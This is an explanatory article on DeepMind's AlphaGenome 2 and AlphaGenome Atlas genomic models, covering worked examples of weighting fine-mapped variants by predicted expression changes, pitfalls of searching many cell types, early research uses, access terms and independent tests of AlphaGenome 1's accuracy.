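Suppose, using invented numbers, that a GWAS links a locus to type 2 diabetes and fine-mapping leaves four candidate variants. A geneticist looks up their scores in beta cells, liver cells and alpha cells, which lie beside beta cells in the pancreas and release a different hormone, glucagon. Each score is the predicted change in a gene's expression, on a log2 scale, when the alternate letter replaces the reference letter.

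| Variant | Probability from fine-mapping | Gene with the largest change | Beta cells | Alpha cells | Liver cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | X | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.35 | X | −0.45 | −0.38 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.15 | Y | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | X | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The GWAS slightly favors variant A, but the model predicts almost no effect for it. The model predicts that variant B lowers expression of gene X in beta cells by 27% and that variant C raises expression of gene Y in liver cells by 41%.

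To combine the two kinds of evidence, the geneticist needs to know how much more often causal variants get large scores than harmless ones do. Loci with a known causal variant could supply an estimate. Suppose they gave these shares, based on each variant's largest score in the three cell types:

| Largest score, ignoring the sign | Causal variants | Harmless variants | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
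| Below 0.1 | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 20% | 8% | 2.5 |
| Above 0.3 | 20% | 2% | 10 |

The weight is the first share divided by the second. Multiplying each variant's fine-mapping probability by its weight gives 0.27 for A, 3.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 0.07 for D. Dividing by their sum, 5.33, gives the new probabilities:

- A: 0.05
- B: 0.66
- C: 0.28
- D: 0.01

B is now the leading candidate, but C remains plausible. If other evidence had already convinced the geneticist that the locus acts through the pancreas, the liver scores would not count. C's largest score would then be 0.05 and its weight 0.67. With the other weights unchanged, B's probability would rise to 0.89 and C's would fall to 0.03. The choice of cell types can therefore affect the probabilities as much as the scores do.

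This calculation can go wrong in at least two ways. Some fine-mapping programs already favor variants in known enhancers. AlphaGenome 2 was trained on maps of open DNA, so multiplying by its scores would partly count the same evidence twice. The causal variant may also be missing from the list, for example because it is a long deletion that the GWAS did not test. The new probabilities would still add up to 1, but every variant on the list would be non-causal.

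The next step is to check which of B's letters the GWAS associates with higher risk. If it is the alternate letter, the prediction implies that people with the riskier letter have lower expression of X in beta cells, which suggests looking for a drug that raises X's activity.

A laboratory could test this by editing B in beta cells grown from stem cells and measuring the expression of X. It should also make the same edit in liver cells, where the model predicts almost no change, and edit A in beta cells, because the GWAS favored it. If the expression of X fell by about a quarter only when B was edited in beta cells, this would strongly support the prediction. To check that X matters for diabetes, the laboratory could then lower its expression directly and see whether the beta cells release less insulin.

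### The risk of searching hundreds of cell types

The geneticist in the example looked at three cell types. Someone who looks at 300 and picks the largest score is much more likely to pick one that is large because of prediction error.

Suppose a harmless variant has no true effect anywhere, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. In any one cell type, the chance of a score beyond 0.3 in either direction is 0.27%. If the errors in 300 cell types are independent, the chance of at least one such score is

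1 − 0.9973³⁰⁰ = 56%

In practice the model tends to make similar errors in similar cells. If the 300 cell types behave like 30 independent groups, the chance of at least one false lead falls to 8%. But a locus with ten harmless candidate variants gives each group ten opportunities for an error, which brings the chance back to 56%. Most loci also have several nearby genes, each with its own score.

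Searching more cell types also weakens the evidence from a large score. Suppose searching all 300 cell types raises the share of harmless variants with a score above 0.3 from 2% to 20%, and the share of causal variants from 20% to 35%. The weight for such a score then falls from 10 to 1.75, so a geneticist who still used 10 would be far too confident that the variant was causal.

The simplest way to avoid being misled by the scores is to choose a few cell types before looking at them, based on what is already known about the disease. Researchers who want to search all cell types can run the same search on control variants. For example, they could take 1,000 variants that have no link to the disease and lie at similar distances from genes, and record each one's largest score in any cell type. If 200 of the controls score at least as high as the candidate, the candidate's score is unremarkable.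 DeepMind's list already contains scores for millions of common variants that could serve as controls, so this check takes little extra computation.

Matching the controls for distance is important because a single threshold for the whole genome could favor variants near the start of a gene. If the model tends to predict smaller effects for variants in distant enhancers, a score of 0.1 may be ordinary for a nearby variant but unusually high for a distant one.

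Even when a large score is real, the cell type with the largest score may not be the right one. In the invented example, B scores −0.45 in beta cells and −0.38 in alpha cells, a difference of 0.07. If each score has an error of 0.1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference is

0.1 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 0.1

The difference is smaller than its own error, so the scores give little reason to prefer beta cells.

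A more accurate model might reduce this error, but related cell types share many transcription factors and enhancers, so a variant may well have nearly the same effect in two of them. In that case the model can correctly predict an effect in both alpha and beta cells without showing which cell type matters for diabetes. To find out, researchers would have to change the expression of X in each cell type and see whether this affects insulin or glucagon release. Until then, reporting that the variant probably acts in hormone-producing cells of the pancreas would be more accurate than naming the cell type with the largest score.

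### AlphaGenome Atlas and the cost of scoring every variant

DeepMind had released a much larger set of predictions, AlphaGenome Atlas, on 8 September 2026, two months before AlphaGenome 2. It contains AlphaGenome 1's scores for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, three for each of its 3 billion letters. The atlas is one petabyte (a million gigabytes) in size, more than 30 times as large as the company's database of protein structures, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

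The two resources differ in the following ways:

| | AlphaGenome 2 scores | AlphaGenome Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Nearly 7 million, common or tied to a trait | All 9 billion single-letter changes |
| Cells | Hundreds of human cell types | Hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues |
| Main strength | Telling related cell types apart | Covering rare and never-observed variants |
| Single score for overall impact | No | Yes |

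The Atlas contains thousands of predictions for each variant, which Google DeepMind condensed into the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score to make them easier to use. The score combines AlphaGenome's predictions with those of AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model for variants that change a protein, so researchers can rank coding and non-coding variants on one scale. DeepMind reports that the AVI score leads on many benchmarks for harmful variants and rare diseases.

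A second dataset, a 283.9-gigabyte file of SHAP values, shows how much each feature contributed to each AVI score (Switzerland Omics, 2026). A variant's SHAP values add up to the difference between its score and a baseline. If the baseline is 0.1 and a variant scores 0.8, for example, splicing might account for 0.5 of the difference and conservation, meaning how little a stretch of DNA has changed during evolution, for the other 0.2. The file is about 1/3,500 the size of the full Atlas, which makes it small enough for many laboratories to download.

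Researchers can look up variants on a free website that requires no programming, or through the API. According to Newzroom dot Africa, the API allows more frequent requests for stored Atlas results than for live predictions.

The AVI score is less useful at a GWAS locus than for finding the cause of a rare disease. A variant behind a severe childhood disease often has a large effect, so a single measure of impact can make it stand out among thousands of candidates. A common variant that slightly raises the risk of diabetes may have a modest score even if it is causal. The score also doesn't show which cell type the variant acts in. Researchers can look for that in the detailed predictions, but these come from AlphaGenome 1, which does not distinguish related cells well.

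Computing cost is probably the main reason that DeepMind did not score all 9 billion changes with AlphaGenome 2. At one second per variant, a cautious estimate for AlphaGenome 1 on an H100 chip, 9 billion variants would take 285 years on a single chip, or about three and a half months on 1,000 chips. AlphaGenome 2 needs a separate run for each condition. If each run also took a second, the rough totals for 300 conditions would be:

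| Task | Time on one chip | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome 1, 9 billion variants | 285 years | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGenome 2, 7 million variants | 67 years | 24 days |
| AlphaGenome 2, 9 billion variants | 86,000 years | 86 years |

Actual run times depend on the hardware and on how efficiently the software handles batches, but scoring every possible change in every condition would take 300 times as many runs with AlphaGenome 2 as with AlphaGenome 1. Scoring only 7 million variants, less than 0.1% of the total, makes the task manageable and still covers most of the variants a GWAS tests.

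To look for a rare causal variant, researchers can use the two models in sequence. They might use the Atlas to narrow the millions of variants in one person's genome to the 50 with the highest AVI scores, then request AlphaGenome 2 predictions for those 50 in 20 relevant cell types. At one second each, the 1,000 predictions would take about 17 minutes. The first step could discard the causal variant if AlphaGenome 1 underestimates its effect in a rare cell type.

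## What researchers have done with the model so far

In early December 2026, AlphaGenome 2 was less than four weeks old, and no group outside Google DeepMind seemed to have published a study that used it. Gayoso and colleagues, who wrote the preprint, all work at the company, which also ran the demonstrations on inflammatory bowel disease, T cells after vaccination and type 2 diabetes.

Four weeks is too short for most laboratory work. A group that requested a prediction on the day of the release would still have to edit the variant into cells, grow those cells into the right type and measure gene expression. The first outside reports will probably contain predictions without experiments, because predictions take only days to produce.

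The earlier tools have a longer record of use. DeepMind told *Nature* that about 9,000 researchers had used the AlphaGenome API by September 2026. Two of the best-documented results, from the Broad Institute and the University of Exeter, were based on AlphaGenome 1's predictions in AlphaGenome Atlas and did not involve AlphaGenome 2.

### What scientists have said about the models

James Lee's comparison of 30 minutes of computing with 18 months of experiments is about a locus that Lee's group had already solved. It is an informed opinion about AlphaGenome 2, not a new finding.

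Well before AlphaGenome 2 was released, scientists had identified the weakness it is meant to fix. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre in January 2026, Kristian Helin, head of the Institute of Cancer Research in London, called AlphaGenome 1 a major advance. Helin thought it predicted the overall level of gene expression well, but described regulation specific to one cell type as "an important challenge".

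Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, reports that when DeepMind released the Atlas, Žiga Avsec, who leads its genomics work, also acknowledged limits in the older model, AlphaGenome. He said it works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters, the stretches of DNA where genes start, but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. Most variants behind common diseases probably act through enhancers, so success with the Atlas on other kinds of variant is only weak evidence that AlphaGenome 2 works for its main use.

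### The DNM1 variant in an unsolved rare disease

Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute used the Atlas to re-examine several unsolved cases of rare disease. They worked with the GREGoR Consortium, which studies genetic disorders that earlier testing has failed to explain. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that also impairs brain function. The AVI score, the Atlas's single measure of a variant's impact, highlighted a variant in *DNM1*, a gene that nerve cells need to signal to one another.

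Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome 1 predicted that the variant creates an extra splice site, so that the cell keeps a piece of RNA it would normally remove. The resulting protein would be 13 amino acids too long. Three letters of RNA encode one amino acid, so the extra piece is presumably 39 letters long.

The prediction also explained why an earlier test, in which researchers sequenced RNA from blood, was inconclusive. The affected version of *DNM1* occurs only in the brain, and blood cells make hardly any of this part of the RNA, so a normal-looking result from blood could not have ruled out the variant.

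Laboratory experiments confirmed the splicing error, according to Kahn, and the findings led to a new classification of the variant as likely pathogenic. That is the second-highest of the five categories clinical geneticists use, and generally means a probability above 90% that the variant causes disease. Google DeepMind says the experiments also revealed nearby variants with similar effects.

The prediction was useful because it specified the gene, the splicing error and the length of the extra protein segment, so the experiment could have disproved it by showing normal splicing. A similar result for AlphaGenome 2 would be an editing experiment that confirms a change predicted to occur in, say, microglia but not neurons.

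Kahn also reports a test on GREGoR cases that researchers had already solved. The AVI score placed the known causal variant among a patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an older ranking method. The improvement is large, but a geneticist who checked only the AVI score's top 50 would still miss the causal variant in 70.5% of cases.

A high score is only a starting point, partly because so many variants have one. A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes, and a score of 30 puts it in the top 0.1%, which still includes 9 million changes.

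### Exeter's search for rare variants

Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter used the Atlas to look for rare non-coding variants that affect protein levels in the blood. The data were whole-genome sequences from more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

Most rare variants have too few carriers for an ordinary association test to detect their effects. Geneticists therefore group rare variants in the same region and compare people who carry any of them with people who carry none. This works poorly if most of the variants in the group are harmless. Kahn reports that in one region, filtering by predicted effect reduced 526 candidates to four.

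Suppose those four variants each raise the level of a protein by one standard deviation, the other 522 have no effect, and ten different people carry each variant. Grouping all 526 gives 5,260 carriers, of whom only 40 have a higher level. The average increase is 0.008 standard deviations, about half its standard error, which is too small for the test to detect. Grouping only the four gives 40 carriers with an average increase of one standard deviation. That is more than six times its standard error and would pass even the strict threshold of a GWAS.

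Filtering this way does not by itself create associations, because the predictions come from DNA and not from the participants' protein levels. But a poor filter can discard active variants. Hawkes found 22% more associations with the filter than without it, which suggests that AlphaGenome 1's predictions separate active variants from harmless ones to some extent. These associations included some with variants that affect PLA2G7, a protein linked to aging, and EGLN1, which helps cells sense oxygen.

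Hawkes then studied body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. UK Biobank contains hundreds of millions of non-coding variants, and Hawkes tested only the 1% with the largest predicted impact. The tests identified 19 regions of the genome. *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), from the university's biomedical research center, NIHR Exeter BRC, describes such regions as a guide for further research.

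The accounts of the study mention no experiment on the 19 regions, so this work is at an earlier stage than the *DNM1* case. Gallagher reports in *AI model from Google's DeepMind reads recipe for life in DNA* that Hawkes has also used AlphaGenome 1 to study the risk of obesity and diabetes, but the results announced in September concern blood proteins and body mass index.

If a rare variant in one of these regions lies in an enhancer, AlphaGenome 2 could help researchers decide whether to start their experiments in fat cells or in the neurons that control appetite.

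### AlphaGenome as one step in a larger study

Other researchers have used AlphaGenome for a small part of a project. *The shared genetic architecture of the TDP‐43 spectrum* examines dementias in which the protein TDP-43 builds up in brain cells. The researchers used fine-mapping to narrow down the variants at each locus. They then used AlphaGenome to predict what variants in the gene *TMEM106B* do, and selected the relevant tracks by searching for words such as "cortex", "neuron" and "microglia".

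*Targeted antisense oligonucleotide mediated exon skipping therapies for a recurrent CEP290 mutation* is about a possible treatment for an inherited disease. Antisense oligonucleotides are short synthetic strands that can make a cell leave a faulty section out of its RNA. The CEP290 variant replaces T with G eight letters before one of the gene's exons. The researchers used AlphaGenome to predict how the variant changes splicing, and averaged the predictions across kidney tracks.

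Both studies selected from many tracks instead of specifying one condition at a time, so they probably used AlphaGenome 1. Averaging across tracks makes sense for a splicing variant that acts in much the same way in every kidney cell, but it can be misleading for an enhancer variant. If the predicted change is −0.5 in one of ten tracks and zero in the others, the average is −0.05, and a researcher may dismiss a large effect in one cell type.

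Google DeepMind now recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses but keeps AlphaGenome 1 available, partly so that researchers can reproduce published results. "AlphaGenome" in a paper can therefore refer to either model. To interpret a claim about cell types, readers need to know the version and the chosen conditions.

Some uses have no direct connection to a disease. Julia Zeitlinger of the Stowers Institute in Missouri used the Atlas's map of recurring DNA sequences to sort transcription factors by what they do. Some open the DNA and activate a gene, while others leave the DNA open but keep the gene silent. Zeitlinger told Kahn that mapping thousands of these sites would otherwise have been impossible. Four decades of experiments have confirmed only a tiny share of the sequences the model predicts are important, so most of the map is still hypothetical.

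Ewan Birney, who directs the European Bioinformatics Institute, said the institute was working to add the AVI score to Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used program for annotating variants. Geneticists could then see the score alongside the information they already consult.

### Who can use AlphaGenome 2, and for what

The online service for AlphaGenome 2 is free only for non-commercial research. Toolome (2026), a directory of AI tools for biology, lists the software that sends requests to the service as open source under the Apache 2.0 license. That license does not cover the model, whose weights have not been released.

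AlphaGenome 1 is more accessible. Academic researchers can download it, and Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* provides instructions for running it.

| | AlphaGenome 1 | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free online service for non-commercial research | Yes | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, for academic use | No |
| Commercial access | Google Cloud | Private preview |

In a private preview, Google decides which companies get access. Newzroom dot Africa notes that the announcement of AlphaGenome 2 gives no commercial prices or request limits. DeepMind's general documentation directs companies to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalog of AI models, or to an email address, without specifying which version they can get.

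Drug companies also need a license to use the Atlas, as Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* explains. Even Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, needs one, according to Kahn. University groups can use the free service to study disease genes.

Outside groups can send the model thousands of variants and compare its scores with experiments. But because they can't download its weights, they can't examine the network's internal values or retrain it with a suspected source of error removed. If DeepMind changes or withdraws the service, researchers may no longer be able to repeat an old analysis. Hospitals may also be unable to send patients' variants to an outside company, even for research.

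The terms forbid researchers from training other machine learning models on the service's outputs. An outside group therefore cannot make an open copy of AlphaGenome 2 by training a new network to imitate its predictions, the method DeepMind used to make the final model from its eight teachers. The rule may also affect smaller projects, such as fitting a statistical model that combines AlphaGenome 2's scores with fine-mapping and measured chromatin accessibility. It is unclear whether this counts as training a machine learning model, so a geneticist would be wise to ask DeepMind first.

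Doctors are not allowed to base clinical decisions on the outputs, such as choosing an epilepsy drug because AlphaGenome 2 predicts that a child's variant lowers a gene's expression in neurons. Researchers may use the prediction to choose an experiment, whose result can then contribute to a diagnosis. Research and diagnosis can be close, as in the *DNM1* case. In another announcement, Google DeepMind calls the Atlas's prediction "crucial supporting evidence" in solving that case, while the Atlas paper, as Kahn describes it, says that such predictions can form only part of the evidence for a diagnosis.

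### How much weight to give the early users' reports

DeepMind chose the scientists who tested the Atlas before its release. Covill, O'Donnell-Luria, Hawkes and Zeitlinger are also co-authors of the paper that describes it, and DeepMind gave the press one of Hawkes's statements. They know the tool well, but they are not independent evaluators.

This matters little for some claims. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the Atlas could simplify the laboratory's work because "we don't actually have to compute anything", and a working scientist can judge that well. The splicing experiment on *DNM1* is good evidence about that variant, whoever proposed it, and another laboratory could repeat it.

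Covill and O'Donnell-Luria re-examined several unsolved cases, and the public accounts describe one success. As with the *ETS2* locus, one success is weak evidence of how often the model is right unless readers know how many cases the researchers tried. The test on solved GREGoR cases is more informative because it includes the failures.

AlphaGenome 2's first users could make their reports similarly informative by publishing every locus they tried, with the predicted cell type and the result of any experiment.

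## Independent tests of AlphaGenome 1 and what they imply for AlphaGenome 2

Nobody outside Google DeepMind seems to have published a test of AlphaGenome 2's accuracy. Outside groups have tested AlphaGenome 1, however, and the two models have much in common, including the million-letter window, a similar network and training on reference genomes. Weaknesses that come from these shared features probably persist in AlphaGenome 2, though any that come from how AlphaGenome 1 handles cell types may have shrunk.

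The largest outside test has the least published detail. Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026) that the institute had tested AlphaGenome 1 on more than half a million new experiments. He said the model performs very well but is "far from perfect". Lehner did not work on the model, but he has some research funding from DeepMind. Robert Goldstone of the Francis Crick Institute thought it did best where DNA follows rigid rules, as in splicing. Gene expression is harder, partly because it depends on a person's environment, which the model does not take as input. The tests with published figures mostly concern gene expression.

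### When the model learns a shortcut

AlphaGenome 1 learned from reference genomes, but researchers use it to predict what happens when the DNA changes. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, warn that models trained mostly on observational data tend to learn coarse statistical associations. Such a model can predict well on unseen parts of the genome and still fail on altered DNA.

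A broken promoter is a possible example. A cell needs a working promoter to start copying a gene, so without one, RNA should disappear along the whole gene unless a second promoter takes over. AlphaGenome 1 predicts the amount of RNA at each position in a gene. In the reference genome, the exons of an active gene occur alongside a working promoter, so the network could learn to predict RNA partly from the exons' sequence. It might then predict the loss of activity at a broken promoter but still predict RNA along the rest of the gene.

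Such a shortcut would make variant scores too small in magnitude. Suppose breaking a promoter lowers a gene's expression from 10 to 1, but the model predicts a drop only to 6. The score would be log₂(6 / 10) = −0.74 instead of log₂(1 / 10) = −3.3, and a geneticist would see a moderate effect even though the gene is nearly silent.

AlphaGenome 2 may avoid some of this problem in its single-cell predictions, which give one expression value per gene, so a loss of expression does not have to reach separate exons. But the network could still infer that value from the gene's own sequence, and its bulk RNA predictions still cover each position. DeepMind's result on linking enhancers to genes is encouraging because doing well at that task requires a model to capture long-distance effects, but it does not test broken promoters. Outside researchers could test both models by disrupting promoters in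 simulation and checking whether the predicted RNA disappears along the whole gene.

### Differences between cell types

DeepMind set out to fix AlphaGenome 1's weakness in telling cell types apart. In the *BEND 2.0* test on liver cancer and leukemia cells, the model predicted a mutation's average effect better than the difference in its effect between the two cell lines. DeepMind also lowered the model's reported advantage over Borzoi in predicting differences between cell types, from 17.4% in the 2025 preprint to 14.7% in the published version, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*.

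Nine months before AlphaGenome 2 came out, Nagai and colleagues also traced this weakness to the regulation that all cells share, which dominates training. One remedy they discuss is to give the network an embedding of the cell's state, for example through FiLM, a technique that AlphaGenome 2 uses. They note that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible designs.

Early conditioning therefore addresses this failing directly, and the TenK10K result suggests that it helps, but how much it helps with mutations measured in the laboratory is unknown. The benchmark's code and fixed data splits are public, so testing AlphaGenome 2 on it should not take long.

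### Can one threshold serve the whole genome?

Geneticists who score thousands of variants need to decide which ones have scores large enough to follow up. Many apply one threshold everywhere, which makes sense only if a score of 0.1 means much the same near one gene as near another. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a July preprint by a single author unaffiliated with DeepMind, tested that assumption.

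The author used existing experiments on 15 promoters and enhancers, in which researchers had made every possible single-letter change to each element and measured the effect of each change with a reporter assay. AlphaGenome 1 then scored the same 20,549 variants. For each element, the author divided the spread of the predicted effects by the spread of the measured effects. A ratio of 1 means the two spreads match. The table shows eight of the 15 elements, and its last column gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects within each element.

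| Gene | Distance from the gene's start (letters) | Predicted spread / measured spread | Correlation within the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *PKLR* | 191 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| *TCF7L2* | 48,297 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

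The ratio varied 177-fold and tended to fall with distance from the gene's start. Its median was 2.3 for elements within 500 letters and 0.1 for those at least 10,000 letters away. No single correction factor can fix this, because the predictions vary too much at some elements and too little at others.

The preprint concludes that no single threshold works for the whole genome. Pooling all the variants and ranking them by the size of their raw scores gave an AUC of about 0.56. This means that a randomly chosen variant with a measured effect outranked a randomly chosen variant without one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

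In a second analysis, of 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of predicted expression changes fell about 25-fold between the promoter and a distance of 100,000 letters. For chromatin accessibility, it fell only about twofold. A single threshold for expression changes would therefore be much harder for distant variants to pass. For example, if the typical spread is 0.05 at a promoter and 0.002 in a distant enhancer, a threshold of 0.1 is twice the typical spread at the promoter but 50 times the typical spread in the enhancer. An enhancer variant with a score of 0.01 would fail, even though its score is five times the typical spread there and clearly stands out from its neighbors.

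The evidence that the model is wrong about distance is weaker than the preprint suggests. A reporter assay puts an enhancer close to the reporter gene, but the *SORT1* enhancer normally lies far from its gene. Its variants may well have smaller effects at that distance than in the assay, and if so, the small changes AlphaGenome 1 predicts would be correct. The author acknowledges that reporter activity need not equal the effect on the natural gene, but still concludes that the model's predictions shrink too fast with distance. Editing the same letters in living cells would test that conclusion better.

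Differences in scale between elements are also only part of the problem. Measuring each score against the typical spread at its own element raised the AUC only from 0.56 to 0.59. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.08 to +0.14, so there may have been no gain. The preprint concludes that the model ranks variants well within a locus, but the correlations it reports support this only for some promoters. The correlations average 0.33 for the eight elements nearest their genes and 0.14 for the other seven. Most disease variants probably act through enhancers, where the ranking was poor.

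Two choices in the design may have made the model look worse than it is. The author counted a variant as having an effect if its p-value was below 0.05, which would include about 5% of the variants that have no effect. Each variant's score was the largest across roughly 400 tracks, not the score for the cells used in the assay.

C228T, a famous cancer mutation in the *TERT* promoter, had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in brain tumor cells. AlphaGenome 1 ranked it 14th, in the top 2%, and predicted the direction of its effect correctly. The preprint also presents this result as a failure, but a laboratory that tested the model's 20 top-ranked variants would have found the mutation.

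### What this means for AlphaGenome 2's raw scores

DeepMind does not recommend a threshold. A team member said so on the company's forum in September 2025, when a user asked for one, and added that calibration might differ between types of variant and measurement. The reply came ten months before the preprint, so it was not a response to the preprint's results.

AlphaGenome 1's quantile scores, which rank each variant against common ones, solve part of the problem by making tracks comparable even when harmless variants tend to get larger scores in one track than in another. They may not correct for distance, though. If the software compares every variant with the same common variants, the order of variants within a track stays the same, and distant enhancers remain at a disadvantage.

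AlphaGenome 2 lacks the quantile scores that help users of the older model compare cell types, even though its users are more likely to make such comparisons. A variant that scores 0.2 in beta cells and 0.1 in T cells may have a larger effect in beta cells, or scores may generally be higher in beta cells. Matched control variants from DeepMind's precomputed scores can help distinguish these possibilities.

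Nobody has published a test of whether AlphaGenome 2's scores shrink with distance as AlphaGenome 1's do. Single-cell training and direct prediction of expression could change the scale of the scores, but neither guarantees that the scale is the same across the genome, so the threshold that gave 90% precision in the TenK10K benchmark may not work equally well for promoters and distant enhancers.

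The preprint also reports that AlphaGenome can score a variant at the wrong position without warning. Published positions for well-known variants often refer to hg19, an older version of the human reference genome, whereas AlphaGenome uses hg38. The position of C228T differs by 115 letters between the two. Given the old position, the service returned a score without an error message, although the reference letter did not match the DNA there. This risk remains in AlphaGenome 2. According to Google DeepMind's documentation, the function that predicts a variant's tracks does not require the reference letter to match the genome, so researchers should check the letter themselves before they trust a score.

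### Predicting differences between people

If a model can predict how each variant changes a gene's expression, it should be able to use the DNA around that gene in a hundred people to predict who makes more of its RNA. This is a harder test than scoring variants one at a time, because each person has a combination of variants and the model has to predict the effects of the important ones correctly.

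Getting the direction of one variant's effect wrong can make a model tend to rank people backwards. Suppose two equally common, independent variants raise a gene's expression by 0.30 and 0.10, and the model predicts −0.05 and +0.04. It has the right direction for the weaker variant, but across people, its predictions have a correlation of about −0.54 with the true genetic effects.

Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested AlphaGenome 1 and an older DeepMind model, Enformer, on data from 953 GTEx donors. Shen chose 300 genes and, in each tissue, correlated their predicted and measured expression across donors. Enformer's correlation was positive for 1,557 of the 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue (45%) and negative for the rest. AlphaGenome 1's was positive for 2,459 (72%). For the gene *CUTALP* in the lung, the correlation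 was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome 1.

The other 28% had the wrong sign. Some of these are probably noise, since a gene whose expression hardly depends on nearby variants can fall on either side of zero by chance. But two simpler methods, trained on the donors' own DNA and expression, did better overall. AlphaGenome 1 significantly beat Elastic Net, a linear method, in only 218 combinations, and Random Forest in 63.

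In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) found a similar pattern in B-cell lines from 100 people. AlphaGenome 1 did better than the other models trained only on reference genomes, but its correlations were still modest. They were significant for 64 genes, apparently out of 200, at a lenient threshold that about 20 would pass by chance. For *HLA-DQA1*, an immune gene, the correlation was −0.15.

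The likely cause of this failing remains in AlphaGenome 2, which still learns from reference genomes and not from differences between people. Distillation does not change this, because the teacher models learned from the same genomes. DeepMind's TenK10K test gives some indirect evidence of progress. AlphaGenome 2 seems to have predicted the direction of effects better than AlphaGenome 1 did, and predicting direction better for single variants should improve predictions for whole genomes. Predicting expression directly would also simplify Shen's test, since Shen had to average the predicted RNA over each gene's full length.

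An outside group could find out now, because AlphaGenome 2 accepts any DNA sequence of a supported length. The group could submit each donor's two copies of the region around a gene. Testing 100 genes in 100 donors and five cell types would require 100,000 predictions, which would take about 28 hours at one second each. The B-cell lines would be a good place to start, because their donors' genomes come from a public project and the researchers would not have to send private DNA to Google.

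### Training on many people's genomes

The obvious remedy is to train on the genomes and gene expression of many people. Li and colleagues did this with 50 people, starting from several existing networks. They did not include AlphaGenome 1 because its weights were not yet public. For genes in the training set, the best version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.194 with measured expression in people left out of training. This was about the same as PrediXcan, a standard linear method that fits each gene separately. The best version's correlation for *HLA-DQA1* was much higher, at 0.74.

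For genes outside the training set, the average stayed near zero. When Li and colleagues increased the number of people from 50 to 250, predictions improved for the genes in the training set but not for the others. PrediXcan averaged 0.216 on those other genes when it was trained on each one. So the genes had a genetic signal to find, but the networks did not learn rules that carried over from one gene to another.

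Nagai and colleagues' explanation is that a thousand genomes contain much less variety than their number suggests, because people's genomes are very similar, neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, and natural selection removes many of the most disruptive changes. The researchers expect more from experiments that deliberately change DNA, such as reporter assays and CRISPR screens, though dense experiments of this kind cover only a few loci so far.

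VariantFormer learns from personal genomes, taking both copies of a person's DNA as input. Biohub's *Genomics research for all* reports that the network has 1.2 billion weights and was trained on 21,000 samples from 2,330 donors, across 54 tissues and seven cell lines. The review *Transformer models in genomics* explains that one part of the network encodes the enhancers and other regulatory elements around a gene, and a second part combines them with the gene's own sequence. According to the review, this improves estimates of the effects of less common variants and of variants specific to one ancestry.

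For protein-coding genes, which matter most in drug development, Biohub reports small gains of 2.2% over methods based on lists of variants and 3.9% over Enformer. If these are relative gains, 2.2% would raise a correlation of 0.200 to 0.204. For other genes, the gains were 16% and 7.3%, respectively. Biohub's comparison does not include either version of AlphaGenome, so it cannot show which approach is better.

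Biohub also tested VariantFormer on *APOE*, the best-known risk gene for Alzheimer's disease. Replacing the gene's risky form with its protective form in patients' genomes lowered their predicted risk, as expected. But the two forms encode different proteins, so their effect on the disease need not come from a change in expression. The predicted risk comes from an additional model that links expression to disease, and that model may have learned the known association. The test is therefore weak evidence that VariantFormer captures how non-coding variants work.

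Training on people's genomes also reintroduces the problem of linkage disequilibrium, which AlphaGenome 2 avoids. A network that attributes an effect to a harmless variant instead of the causal one beside it may fail in a population where the two occur separately. Li and colleagues trained a model on 50 Europeans and found that the benefit of this training shrank when they tested the model on 89 Yoruba people from Nigeria. The drop tended to be larger for genes whose linkage patterns differed more between the two groups, although no single factor explained it.

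A model that predicts a person's gene expression well can therefore still be poor at finding the causal variant. VariantFormer was also trained on whole tissues and cell lines, so it has little basis for distinguishing a macrophage from the other cells in gut tissue. AlphaGenome 2's training data are better suited to distinguishing cell types, but outside researchers don't have its weights, so they cannot combine the two approaches by training it further on donors' genomes.
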